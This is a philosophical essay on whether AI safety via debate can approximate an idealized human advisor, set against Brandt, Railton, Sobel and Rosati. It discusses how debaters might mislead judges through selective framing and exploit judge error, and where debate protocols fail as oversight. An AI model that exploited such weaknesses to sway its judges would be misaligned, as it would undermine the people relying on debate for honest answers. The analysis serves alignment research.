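For Ana's question about the order, M might list everything she cares about, ask her how far each life would serve each of these things, break the difficult questions into easier ones, and combine her answers. A full run might ask her a hundred thousand questions. Ana would have the relevant facts when she answered each one, so M(H) would add information and patience to her own judgment, which is a good part of what Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton add. But Ana+ forms her wish after considering each life as a whole, while M combines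 many separate answers by a rule. If considering each life as a whole would have changed what Ana wants, M(H) won't reflect that change.

The choice of plan matters too. The theorems in the 2025 paper cover questions on which exactly one answer, "yes" or "no", has a proof that would survive complete checking. This is a reasonable assumption about caffeine, because if two careful plans give opposite answers, one of them contains a mistake. On whether Ana may keep paying for her father's care, one plan might be to add up everyone's interests, and another might be to work out what an impartial observer would approve of in children generally. People might endorse every step of both plans even if they led to opposite answers. Each answer would then have a proof that survives checking, and the theorems wouldn't apply.

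A defender of debate could reply that the two plans can't both be right, so at least one must contain a step people would reject if they heard the best objection to it. That may be true, but it assumes that people's moral judgments would converge under enough criticism. Smith's account of reasons needed the same assumption, and he admitted it might be false.

### The stability condition

Making Alice write out everything gives up much of what made short debates attractive. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, goes back to splitting claims into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Human judgment settles the last part.

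Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 1% chance of being the false one. He can still say that the whole claim is false, because it needs all 100 parts to be true. Whichever part Alice picks, his estimate is almost right, so she gains almost nothing.

Unfortunately Bob can do the same to a true claim. If all 100 parts really are true, he can still put a 1% doubt on each and call the whole claim false, and he won't be far wrong about any single part. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can tolerate small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. Suppose we change the answers to the parts at random, so that each answer has at most a probability ε of changing. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes are correlated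 with each other. The claim with 100 necessary parts has a ρ of 100, which is very poor. (The definition itself took some care to get right. An earlier version used the probability of each part given the others, and the main theorem failed until three of the authors corrected it.)

The stability condition protects Alice, who may lose with a true argument if it is unstable. An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so instability can lead the protocol to reject true arguments but not to accept false ones.

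*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explicitly requires that a debater's conclusion not be too sensitive to errors in the parts of her argument. Alice divides her claim into parts, and she loses at once if Bob can show that it fails this requirement. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion rests on each one. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because two-thirds of published papers support it. If most papers do not, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so checking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she instead claims support from 50 papers out of 99, the protocol rules her argument out, because a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

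The difference grows quickly when each part has parts of its own. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and five thousand runs would catch it more than 99% of the time. If every claim has 99 parts, checking every part would take about 9.5 billion questions. With ρ at 50, the guarantee drops to about 1 in 312 million per run. This protocol makes honesty the best policy for both debaters on each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. The protocol's designers also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment purely as an oracle. Doing better might require something like reading the code behind human judgment, which they think implausible.

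A similar condition appears without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can prove its answer to a weaker judge if, for example, the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies were wrong.

### Do moral judgments meet the condition?

Some moral arguments meet the stability condition. If Ana asks whether she should give anything to charity, there may be a dozen fairly independent reasons in favour, and she could reject several without changing the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to hold where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and legal argument, and they suggest that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on each step. They consider the condition natural for fuzzy human judgments, since we should be suspicious of any argument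 that needs many imprecise judgments to be exactly right.

But much of moral philosophy looks more like the proofs. An argument that Ana must give away most of her income may depend on the claims that distance makes no moral difference, that failing to help is comparable to doing harm, and that her own projects don't outweigh strangers' lives. Rejecting any one of these would block the conclusion. If an argument has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Short arguments like this are still usable, since ρ is no larger than the number of steps, but ρ compounds when the steps need arguments of their own.

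Close choices are harder. If the considerations for and against the religious order are nearly even for Ana, there may be no stable argument for either answer, and Alice would then lose whichever one she defended. That may be the right outcome for a scientific question with balanced evidence, but Ana+ could still form a clear wish about Ana's life from considering the balance as a whole. The condition therefore excludes some of the questions on which Ana would most want an advisor.

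The 2026 protocol also assumes that everybody accepts, at the outset, a simple rule for combining the parts, such as a majority vote among published papers. On moral questions, people often disagree about the rule itself. If the parts are the interests of everyone affected and the rule is to add them up, the debate can only reach Railton's kind of answer, and a debater who thinks Ana's father has a special claim on her cannot win. Irving and colleagues were aware of a version of this problem. They thought that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by something like addition, but were unsure about other cases.

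Correlated mistakes cause further trouble. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define "fuzzy tasks" as those with no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They warn that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ana's affection for her father might bias her answers to twenty questions that look separate. Stability allows for correlation only if each answer is unlikely to be wrong, so it does not protect against a bias that distorts most of the answers most of the time.

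Irving's 2025 post deals with a milder case, in which people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which. He suggests letting Bob rewrite the oracle's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the mistakes. But the fraction people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. As Irving points out, people might be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet and wrong about nearly all the strange ones that trained debaters steer them to. This seems especially likely in ethics, where arguments often depend on cases that nobody has ever faced.

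A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when so many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with the original answers gives some idea of the error rate. This is convincing for the caffeine studies, but for questions about value it assumes that what people think after longer reflection is closer to the truth, so it again measures the actual judge against the idealized one.

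The judge's error rate matters a great deal if AI systems learn through debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debaters who learn over many rounds from the judge's verdicts and never see the true answers. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct a problem that the best learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner's number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate falls towards the rate of wrong labels, but in this model it may never get that low.

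### What the proponents say they are aiming at

"AI safety via debate" (2018) does not define a correct answer to a moral question. Irving and colleagues say that they have no prior definition of honesty either, and rely on competition between the debaters to produce it. They allow for questions with no clear answer. A debater may argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the judge should reward this unless the opponent can name an advantage of one that nothing about the other offsets. For moral questions, they propose testing debate indirectly, by finding a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and seeing whether longer debates reduce the bias. This test doesn't require a list of correct answers, but the experimenters still have to agree on which answers count as biased.

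*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Amanda Askell, still gives the fullest statement of the target, which is the answer an idealized person would give. M(H) is instead the output of a computation. The complexity papers treat this computation as a good model of extended reflection, but they don't argue that the two would agree on questions of value.

Since 2025, proponents have tended to describe the aim of debate as safety. Irving's post assumes that M(H) is safe, not that it is true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is aligned, meaning that it will not autonomously pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm. This is a sensible aim and a much easier target than an ideal advisor's verdict. A system could meet it and still give Ana mediocre advice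 about the religious order. Lechner and colleagues are more ambitious. Their framework treats our true preferences as a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI system. But they assume that the function exists, and an ideal-advisor theory is one account of what it might be.

Researchers who work on aligning AI usually say little about what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024, nearly all chosen from work that cites four influential papers on training AI with human feedback. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values they had in mind. Only 9% treated values as principles. The 79% figure is approximate, because the researchers who read the papers agreed only about three-quarters of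 the time on whether a paper defined value, but it would take a lot of misreading to change the overall picture. Letting preferences stand in for values also ignores the problem raised by the example of the woman with the high-school sweetheart, that people can prefer what is bad for them.

### Other ways to aim at idealized judgment

Some writers have proposed aiming AI directly at idealized judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a person who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes, one of which contains it. She guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense she wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that a very powerful AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agree.

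This proposal bases the answer on what people would want if they were wiser, which the AI system has to predict. Debate instead asks people as they are a great many small questions. This is easier to check, since Ana can confirm her own answer to a small question, while nobody can confirm what a wiser humanity would want. But if Ana's answers share a prejudice, M(H) will probably reproduce it, whereas an extrapolated Ana might have outgrown it.

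Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) considers several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences. Following informed preferences would avoid many mistakes. But Gabriel points out that a well-informed person may still want things that harm others, and that deciding how to correct her preferences is also difficult. He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory.

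In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an AI advisor that would have the qualities of Firth's ideal observer but take its moral principles from the user. This makes it a cross between the ideal observer and the ideal advisor. If Ana said that she puts her family first and otherwise wants to do as much good as possible, the AI would work out what this implies for her income, without being swayed by tiredness or guilt as she might be.

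Critics object that it takes those commitments too much for granted. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, worry that the user's own moral reasoning doesn't improve, because she does little more than enter her values at the start and accept or reject the advice at the end. They would prefer a system that questions her. Yuxin Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, add that people's moral values are not fixed in a way that lets a machine be tuned to them, and that people may not respond to its advice as its designers expect.

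Debate seems to meet some of these objections, because an opponent can attack Ana's principles as easily as her facts. But Irving and colleagues point out that developers need the debate only for training. Once a system has learned to give answers it could defend, it can answer without debating, so Ana need never hear the argument.

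## Does a judge who has heard every argument become the idealized person?

Suppose Ana does hear the argument, as the judge of one debate. Even if both debaters play perfectly, her verdict can differ from that of the exhaustive judge, who has heard every argument and reply either side could make.

### Room for one reply

Alice's one reason for the religious order is the calm Ana feels on her retreats. Suppose it has a weight of 10, where weight roughly measures how far a consideration moves Ana. Bob has two replies: Ana would miss practising law, which weighs 6, and she would see her elderly father only four times a year, which weighs 7. The rules allow Bob only one reply, so he loses 10 to 6 if he mentions the law and 10 to 7 if he mentions her father. But a judge who had heard both replies would weigh their combined 13 against Alice's 10 and side with Bob.

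The vacation debate that Irving and colleagues describe avoids this problem, because the passport either rules out Bali or doesn't. In Ana's debate, Bob's best reply fails only because it is too small, so she can't infer that both replies together would be too small. Irving and colleagues recognize this difficulty for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This would stop Alice from winning by complaining that 6 isn't much, but it wouldn't give Bob room for his second reply.

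In a longer debate, Bob would make his second reply, Alice would have nothing to add, and Bob would win, which is also the exhaustive judge's verdict. More generally, let m be the winner's lead when the debate stops, u the total weight of what the winner has left unsaid, and v the total weight of what the loser has left unsaid. The exhaustive judge agrees with the verdict if m + u > v. If the debate stops when Bob has mentioned only Ana's father, Alice wins with m = 3, u = 0 and v = 6. Since m + u is less than v, the debate has stopped too early.

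Ana can't check this condition, because she would need to know what she hasn't heard. Irving and colleagues propose asking judges for their opinion after different statements, and would count it as a failure if each new statement were still changing the judge's opinion at the end. But Ana would have favoured Alice both after the opening and after Bob's reply, so she would have looked settled even though more argument would still have changed her mind.

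Bob may not need more time if the rules let him state a total. He says that Ana would lose 13 and gain 10 from the order, Alice challenges the 6 for the law, Ana agrees that it is 6, and Bob wins. This idea appears in *AI safety via debate*. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved a theorem about every yes-or-no question that ideal debaters can settle in a debate of manageable length. For these questions, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the question is a million bits long, that logarithm is about 20. So the judge need not hear all of the material, and the result often depends on how the debaters organize it.

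Both remedies depend on how the considerations combine. Ana's regrets about her clients and her father may overlap, since both are partly about leaving people who rely on her. Together they might weigh 9, in which case Alice deserved to win and Bob's total of 13 was misleading. Alice could point this out, but Ana would then have to judge the two regrets together, which adding up their weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

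The debate rules can also make the result differ from an exhaustive judge's verdict. In the original proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in a single one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob adds that the order forbids letters, and Alice shows that it doesn't, she wins. An exhaustive judge would disregard that claim and still count 13 against 10. Under perfect play, Bob would never have made the claim, so this difference would disappear.

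### What argument adds to a person

Even with unlimited time, a perfect memory, and every argument heard, Ana may not become Ana+, her idealized self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how defenders of ideal-advisor theories add requirements on the fully informed self as they answer objections. That self needs information about every life open to her, the capacity to understand it, experience of each of those lives, and skill in fitting means to ends.

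The formal theory of debate does not require the judge to become the idealized person. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats human judgment as an oracle with a fixed answer to each question, so a judge's answer to one question can't depend on what she heard before it. The protocol selects good questions for the oracle but doesn't improve the oracle itself. Any improvement in a real judge has to come from what the debaters tell her.

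Debate works best on non-moral facts that somebody can check, such as the order's rules on visits or the cost of Ana's father's care. Each debater gains by mentioning facts that help its case, so an exhaustive judge would hear every relevant fact that either system knows. That comes close to Brandt's standard, which limits the facts to the science of the day. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of teaching notes, lists this limit as a problem, since a fact that science hasn't established yet could matter just as much. Railton's A+ also knows everything about his own constitution, and no debater knows that much about Ana. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Similarly, nobody in the debate can check how Ana would feel in her tenth year in the order. The debaters can tell her what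 happened to other lawyers who took vows, and she has to guess from there.

Debaters can do nearly all the work of tracing the logical consequences of a judge's beliefs. Ana believes that she should help strangers whenever it costs her little. Alice points out that after each small gift the next one also costs little, so Ana's principle would lead her to give away most of her income. A judge can even check steps that she doesn't fully understand. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, where the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. If forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then so is the free functor, and a reader who knows none of these terms can see that this follows. But logic shows Ana only that she can't keep both her principle and her savings. She could become consistent by giving up either, and learning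 more consequences won't settle which one she should give up.

Debate approximates freedom from reasoning error, since the debaters have a reason to point out mistakes. But a correction fails if Ana won't accept it. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and Irving and colleagues worry that no reply will change the judge's mind about a falsehood the judge believed from the start. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who prove better at judging. These remedies work well for a question about caffeine, but if the question is what would be good for Ana, outvoting her replaces the person whose desires were supposed to count. Irving and colleagues also cite an experiment in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, so a calmer judge isn't always more accurate.

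Some desires don't respond to correction. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett gives the example of someone who eats compulsively while fully aware of the dangers. Brandt has to call this desire rational for the same reason he has to call a stubborn phobia rational. Sennett thinks it may be more natural to recognize a third category of non-rational desires, which facts neither strengthen nor weaken. If Ana's wish for security is like this, hearing every argument will leave it unchanged, and its survival won't show that it should count in the verdict.

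Vividness is harder to get from an opponent. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's explanation of Brandt's requirement, the person should receive the information when she is alert, with plenty of detail and "with no hesitation or doubt about its truth". Debate produces doubt. When Alice describes the peace of singing before dawn and Bob replies that many newcomers find it exhausting, Ana's estimate becomes more accurate, but she pictures the life less vividly. Each debater also has a reason to describe only one side vividly. Brandt wanted the person to receive the information when it could affect the desire. For prayers at four in the morning, that might mean hearing about them at that hour, but Ana hears about them in a comfortable chair after lunch. Even a very good description may not let her know what that life is like from the inside.

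Nothing in the debate makes Ana impartial either. Its rules treat the two answers equally, but they don't ensure that she weighs people's interests equally. If Bob is arguing that Ana may keep her income, he can remind her how much she enjoys her holidays. Firth's ideal observer would care no more about Ana's holidays than about anyone else's. Alice can point this out, and the instructions can tell Ana to disregard her own interests, but Ana still has to do so herself. Her partiality is not a problem for the question about the order, because Ana+ ought to favour Ana.

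The last condition is continuity, which requires that the idealized person still be recognizably the one who started. Ana clearly meets it after a single debate, but perhaps not after all of them. The philosopher Don Loeb objected in 1995 that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's wishes should bear on the actual person's good. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes this objection along with the economist Tyler Cowen's blunter remark that a self with radically different capacities "is a different individual altogether".

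Loeb turned the point into a dilemma. A person's good should depend both on her own desires and on getting the facts right, but a theory that satisfies one demand tends to fail the other. Brandt stays close to the actual person but leaves out facts she could never absorb, while Railton includes all the facts but relies on somebody who may no longer be much like her. Debate faces the same dilemma. After one debate, Ana is roughly where Brandt would put her, and each further argument moves her towards Railton's A+.

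Ana might also change abruptly. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. Afterwards he wants his actual self to convert too, and his actual self can reasonably refuse. If something similar happened to Ana halfway through the arguments, we would want to know whether she was converted by a fact or by the way Alice put it.

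### The same facts, put differently

So far the weights have been fixed numbers, but a weight may depend on how a consideration is described. The 7 for Ana's father was for "four visits a year." He will probably live about five more years, so Bob could say instead that she would see him only twenty more times, and that might weigh 11. Alice could say that Ana would see him every season, and that might weigh 4. Ana knows his age and can work out the number of visits herself, so none of these descriptions tells her anything new.

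Velleman raised this problem against Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), and Loeb pressed it again in 1995. A person takes in facts through words, pictures or memories, and different accurate representations of the same fact can move her differently, so knowing all the facts doesn't fix a single response. Requiring an ideally vivid representation doesn't help, since "twenty more times" and "every season" are both vivid. To pick the description that gives Ana the best desires, we would already need to know which desires are best.

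The objection applies equally to the exhaustive judge. An argument can be worded in as many ways as the facts it mentions, and a judge who heard every argument in one wording might side with Alice, while a judge who heard them in another might side with Bob. This is a form of path dependence, in which the verdict depends on the order or manner in which someone encounters the same material. If this is common, there is no single exhaustive judge for an actual debate to approximate.

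Brandt can reply that he excluded evaluative language because, as Sennett explains, he thought it could smuggle in somebody's values. This rules out telling Ana that she would be abandoning her father, but not "twenty more times". The repetition Brandt required may also help, since the shock of a new phrase tends to wear off. If Ana said all three descriptions to herself every day for a month, her reactions might converge, but Brandt's theory gives no reason to expect that. Sennett also argues that Brandt had no right to separate the facts and logic in psychotherapy from everything else a therapist does. If Sennett is right, we have little evidence about the effect of facts alone.

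Brandt's definition at least ties the answer to the person's actual psychology. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he says that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that the word "would" brings back imagined circumstances, so Brandt hasn't separated what actually happens from what conceivably might. Even if we grant Brandt the distinction, there is one fact about what would happen if Ana reflected "twenty more times" and another about what would happen if she reflected "every season", and he needs a reason to prefer one of them.

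Railton's theory handles this better. His A+ has unlimited imagination, so he can hold every description in mind at once. He also knows his own psychology, including which phrases would sway him, and can allow for this as Lonnie-Plus allows for Lonnie's dislike of clear fluids. Lonnie's dehydration also stays the same however anyone describes it, and Railton thinks such facts make something good for a person. But Ana's question has no obvious equivalent of dehydration. To correct for the pull of a phrase, Ana+ needs some idea of how much four visits a year ought to matter to her, and there is no readily available measure of that which doesn't depend on how the visits are described.

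Sobel suggests a way to choose among descriptions without knowing the answer first. Someone running a careful test of which ice cream you like best would cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you were equally hungry each time, and vary the sequence. She can do this without knowing which flavour you will prefer, because the purpose is to give you an accurate impression of each. By the same standard, the best description of life in the order is the one that conveys most accurately what it would be like. This standard rules out a lot of rhetoric. It is less help in choosing between "twenty more times" and "every season", because each brings out something true that the other hides, and the judge cannot settle the matter by trying the life, as you can by tasting ice cream.

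Fumagalli defends a more modest response, which he takes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. On this view, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If her choices vary, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Sometimes one can still give a range, such as the least and the most that she would pay.

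To apply this test to Ana, suppose that, depending on the description, her calm weighs between 8 and 12, the loss of her law practice between 5 and 7, and the visits to her father between 4 and 11. Bob's total then lies between 9 and 18, which overlaps with Alice's range of 8 to 12, so there is no verdict. If the visits never weighed less than 8, Bob's total would be at least 13 and he would win under every description. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how wide the ranges are. Fumagalli thinks people's choices are rarely so inconsistent that we can't recover any preferences from them, though Bernheim concedes that the method may not distinguish much between options where inconsistency is pervasive. Fumagalli also restricts his defence to preferences formed with accurate information and considered judgment. He thinks preferences formed with complete information and unlimited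 cognitive powers are an untenable standard, so his defence supports the exhaustive judge less than it supports an ordinary well-informed Ana.

An opponent who can reframe every point seems at first to solve the problem. If Alice relies on "every season", Bob can answer with "twenty more times", and Ana will have heard both framings. A debater whose argument fails once someone rephrases it should expect to lose, and a preference that survives two capable systems trying to change it has passed a harder test than Brandt's.

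But the opponent also widens the ranges. In ordinary life Ana would meet a handful of descriptions, most of them not designed to move her. In a debate, two systems search for the phrase with the strongest effect, and the last speaker's phrase is the freshest in her mind. The systems don't observe Brandt's exclusions either. They couldn't do so when debating whether Ana ought to give away her income, since an argument about what she owes to strangers has to use evaluative language.

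Reframing by an opponent therefore removes the problem when one of the descriptions was misleading or when the ranges don't overlap, but it makes things worse for close questions. Running several debates would show which case Ana is in. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates on the same question so that each side speaks first once, which resembles varying the order of the ice creams. If Ana's verdict changed, the sensible conclusion would be that she has no settled preference to discover. Irving and colleagues allow a debater to argue for that kind of conclusion, but they warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. On ethical questions, that might well be the best strategy if another description is always available.

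### When the judge is someone else

All of this assumes that Ana is the judge. If developers used debates about lives like hers to train an AI system, the judge would more likely be a paid rater, say Ben, who has never met her. Even Ben might not give most of the verdicts, because Irving and colleagues expect human time to be too expensive for every debate and propose training a model to predict what human judges would decide.

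If Ben hears every argument about whether Ana should enter the order, he becomes at best Ben+, the idealized version of himself. If Ben+ loves solitude, he may warmly wish it on Ana, but that isn't enough to show that it is good for her. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often. More knowledge might sharpen John's wish, but it would still concern John's convenience, not what is good for the neighbour. Shemmer suspects that the same is true of a person and his own idealized self. If the idealized self wants a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the counterpart. We trust the idealized self only because we expect him to adjust his preferences to the other's situation with some goodwill, and the theory has no rule for how he should do this. An obvious rule would be to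 leave out whatever the actual person wouldn't enjoy, but this is circular in the same way as requiring the advisor to be benevolent.

The developers could ask Ben what Ana+ would want for Ana, instead of what he wants for her. His own love of solitude would then be irrelevant, and he could weigh evidence about Ana as a juror would. He would only have to predict the idealized person, not become her. This seems better, and it makes the debate easier to understand, since it would be an attempt to discover a fact about Ana. But the debaters would have to know a great deal about her in particular. Otherwise, Ben will fill the gaps with what people like him would want.

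A model trained on many raters may also give verdicts that don't match the judgment of any one of them, so idealizing it by giving it every argument would produce nobody's ideal advisor. This matters less for the question about Ana's income, because Firth's observer isn't an improved version of anyone in particular. It is therefore no objection to Ben that he isn't Ana, and he may even be the better judge, since neither the money nor the father is his.

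## Can one person know what very different lives are like?

Neither Ana nor Ben has ever lived in a religious order. Ana+, the idealized Ana, has to know what it would be like for Ana to live in one, to practise law for another thirty years, or to lead any other life open to her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is "unworkable". Connie Rosati published a related argument the following year. If they are right, a longer or better debate wouldn't bring Ana closer to her ideal advisor, because there is no such person.

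### Hearing about a life and living it

The easiest way to learn about a life is to hear about it from someone else. Sobel objects that people cannot evaluate some lives without having experienced them. A description is sometimes enough, since most people can tell from one that they would hate a winter on a fishing trawler. But a description relies on comparison with things the listener has already felt, such as cold and seasickness, so it fails when she has felt nothing similar enough.

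Sobel objects that an idealized person who lived each of her possible lives in turn, remembering them all, still couldn't know what some experiences in those lives would be like. She could have only one first kiss, for example. After that, she couldn't find out what her other possible first kisses would have been like for her if she had never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls living the lives in turn the serial version of the idealization and adds an example involving a public event. If all of a man's possible lives included 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its genuine effect on him only in the first life he lived.

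The damage in both examples is a loss of novelty, but a change in what the person cares about would be more serious. If Ana spent thirty years in the order and then thirty in the law, she might find most disputes about money slightly absurd, and rank the law lower than a woman who had never left it would. If she lived the two lives the other way round, she might find the order's rules petty. The theory gives no reason to start with either life, and ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different sequences. The path dependence that arises with arguments therefore arises with whole lives too.

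Sobel thinks the most plausible repair is to add forgetting. Ana+ lives one life, forgets it entirely, lives the next as though it were her only one, and recovers all her memories at the end. This lets her experience the first kiss in each life as her first. But when her memories return, she looks back on these lives from a viewpoint she had in none of them. She may remember that singing before dawn once meant more to her than anything else, but no longer feel why. She might therefore be a bad judge of the lives she remembers.

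The process might also drive her mad. We could simply stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and a co-author point out that anyone similar enough to Ana to set the standard for her good might go mad from the process, in which case no sane candidate exists. This worry depends on ordinary human frailty and seems less important than the loss of meaning.

Suppose the memories never return. Then one Ana knows life as a nun, another knows life as a lawyer, and so on, and each rates the only life she knows. If the nun rates her life 9 out of 10 and the lawyer rates hers 8, it doesn't follow that life as a nun is better for Ana. The nun's 9 measures how well her life meets standards she acquired partly by living it, and the lawyer's 8 measures a different life against different standards. Someone has to weigh the two ratings against each other, but everyone available knows only one of the lives.

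The same problem appears within a single life, because people's outlooks change as they age. Campbell asks whether we should idealize Susan at 5, 20 or 50. Each might become a different advisor. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one Susan's wishes against another's.

### An advisor with no character of her own

The discussion so far concerns how the advisor could acquire her knowledge, but Rosati's argument would apply even if she simply had it. Norlin explains the argument through a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person can fully appreciate the sympathetic life only if she can feel a friend's embarrassment as if it were partly her own, and the obtuse life only if she can enjoy saying whatever she likes without noticing that anyone minds. Normal people can fully appreciate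 either life only if they already have the character for it. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character as she turned from one to the other, so she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either.

Ana's case works the same way. A nun who has grown into the life may be glad to hear the bell at four in the morning, while to a lawyer it means lost sleep. If Ana+ judges the bell with the lawyer's temperament, she sees the religious life from outside, and if she judges it with the nun's, she has already sided with the order. If she can hear it equally well both ways, she knows what it is worth to each woman but has no evident reason to side with either.

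Shemmer summarises the objection by saying that the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. He thinks it succeeds against full-information theories in their usual form, but that a reworked version of Railton's view could escape it. Norlin is less convinced, arguing that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. That is fair, but even if the advisor is possible, the theory also requires a fact about what she would want, and an advisor with no settled character gives us little reason to expect one.

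### How good does the advisor have to be?

The argument is persuasive partly because it requires an advisor who never misjudges a life, a standard hardly any judgment meets. Campbell observes that someone who ranks thirty-one flavours of ice cream will be fuller by the end, may have forgotten the fifth flavour by the twelfth, and may rate mint chocolate chip higher if it follows lima bean. Nobody concludes from these distortions that people have no favourite flavours.

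If the advisor's verdict only tracks a fact about Ana, the advisor can be slightly wrong and still useful. But if the verdict is what makes something good for Ana, it can't be wrong, and whatever distorted the advisor's judgment becomes part of what is good for Ana. crazy88 and the co-author make a similar distinction. A definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a technique that an AI system uses to find out what people value only has to be accurate enough. AI debate is such a technique, so a few errors wouldn't discredit it, provided that something other than the debate determines what counts as an error.

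Another modest reply is that an account of a person's good could leave some lives unranked and still be useful, just as "bald" is a useful word even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Ana+ might say confidently that Ana would be better off in either the order or the law than in thirty years of gambling and debt, and decline to rank the order against the law. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole approach is unworkable. But the unranked pairs will tend to be lives that would turn Ana into different people, and those are the choices on which she most wants advice.

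One could also replace the single advisor with a group. crazy88 and the co-author describe a parliament, inspired by an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many simulated versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to forget anything, and the vote replaces the single standpoint from which one advisor would compare the lives. But the members haven't experienced each other's lives, so most would vote on the religious life without having led it. The outcome also depends on who gets a seat. Thirty lawyers and five nuns would tend to favor the law, and if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members chosen at random would be insane. The two writers accept that this may not work as a definition of value, but say they would feel better informed about their own values if they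 knew how such a parliament had voted.

Rosati's argument applies to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options. Norlin suggests requiring only what the person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this, since she herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This standard would suit debate well, because Ana, rested and calm after a thorough debate, already comes close to meeting it. But what she is capable of knowing depends on what she does. She can't know the life of the order from inside until she has lived it for some years, and by then she may no longer be able to see the law as she sees it now. Under the weaker standard, her advisor may therefore depend on whether she enters.

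### Memory, comparison and plain facts

Other critics think that one person can know several lives well enough to choose among them. Beaulieu (1997) argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that full information would change a person's motives in beneficial ways, and that with enough memory she could appreciate differing viewpoints.

People can know something of very different lives by remembering their own past. A mother may remember very well what free Saturdays were like before she had children, and a convert may remember her years of unbelief. But the mother can remember that free Saturdays were precious to her without still finding them precious, and she compares the two lives with the values she has now, as a mother. Remembering more would give her more detail about those Saturdays, but it isn't clear that it would make her value them as she once did.

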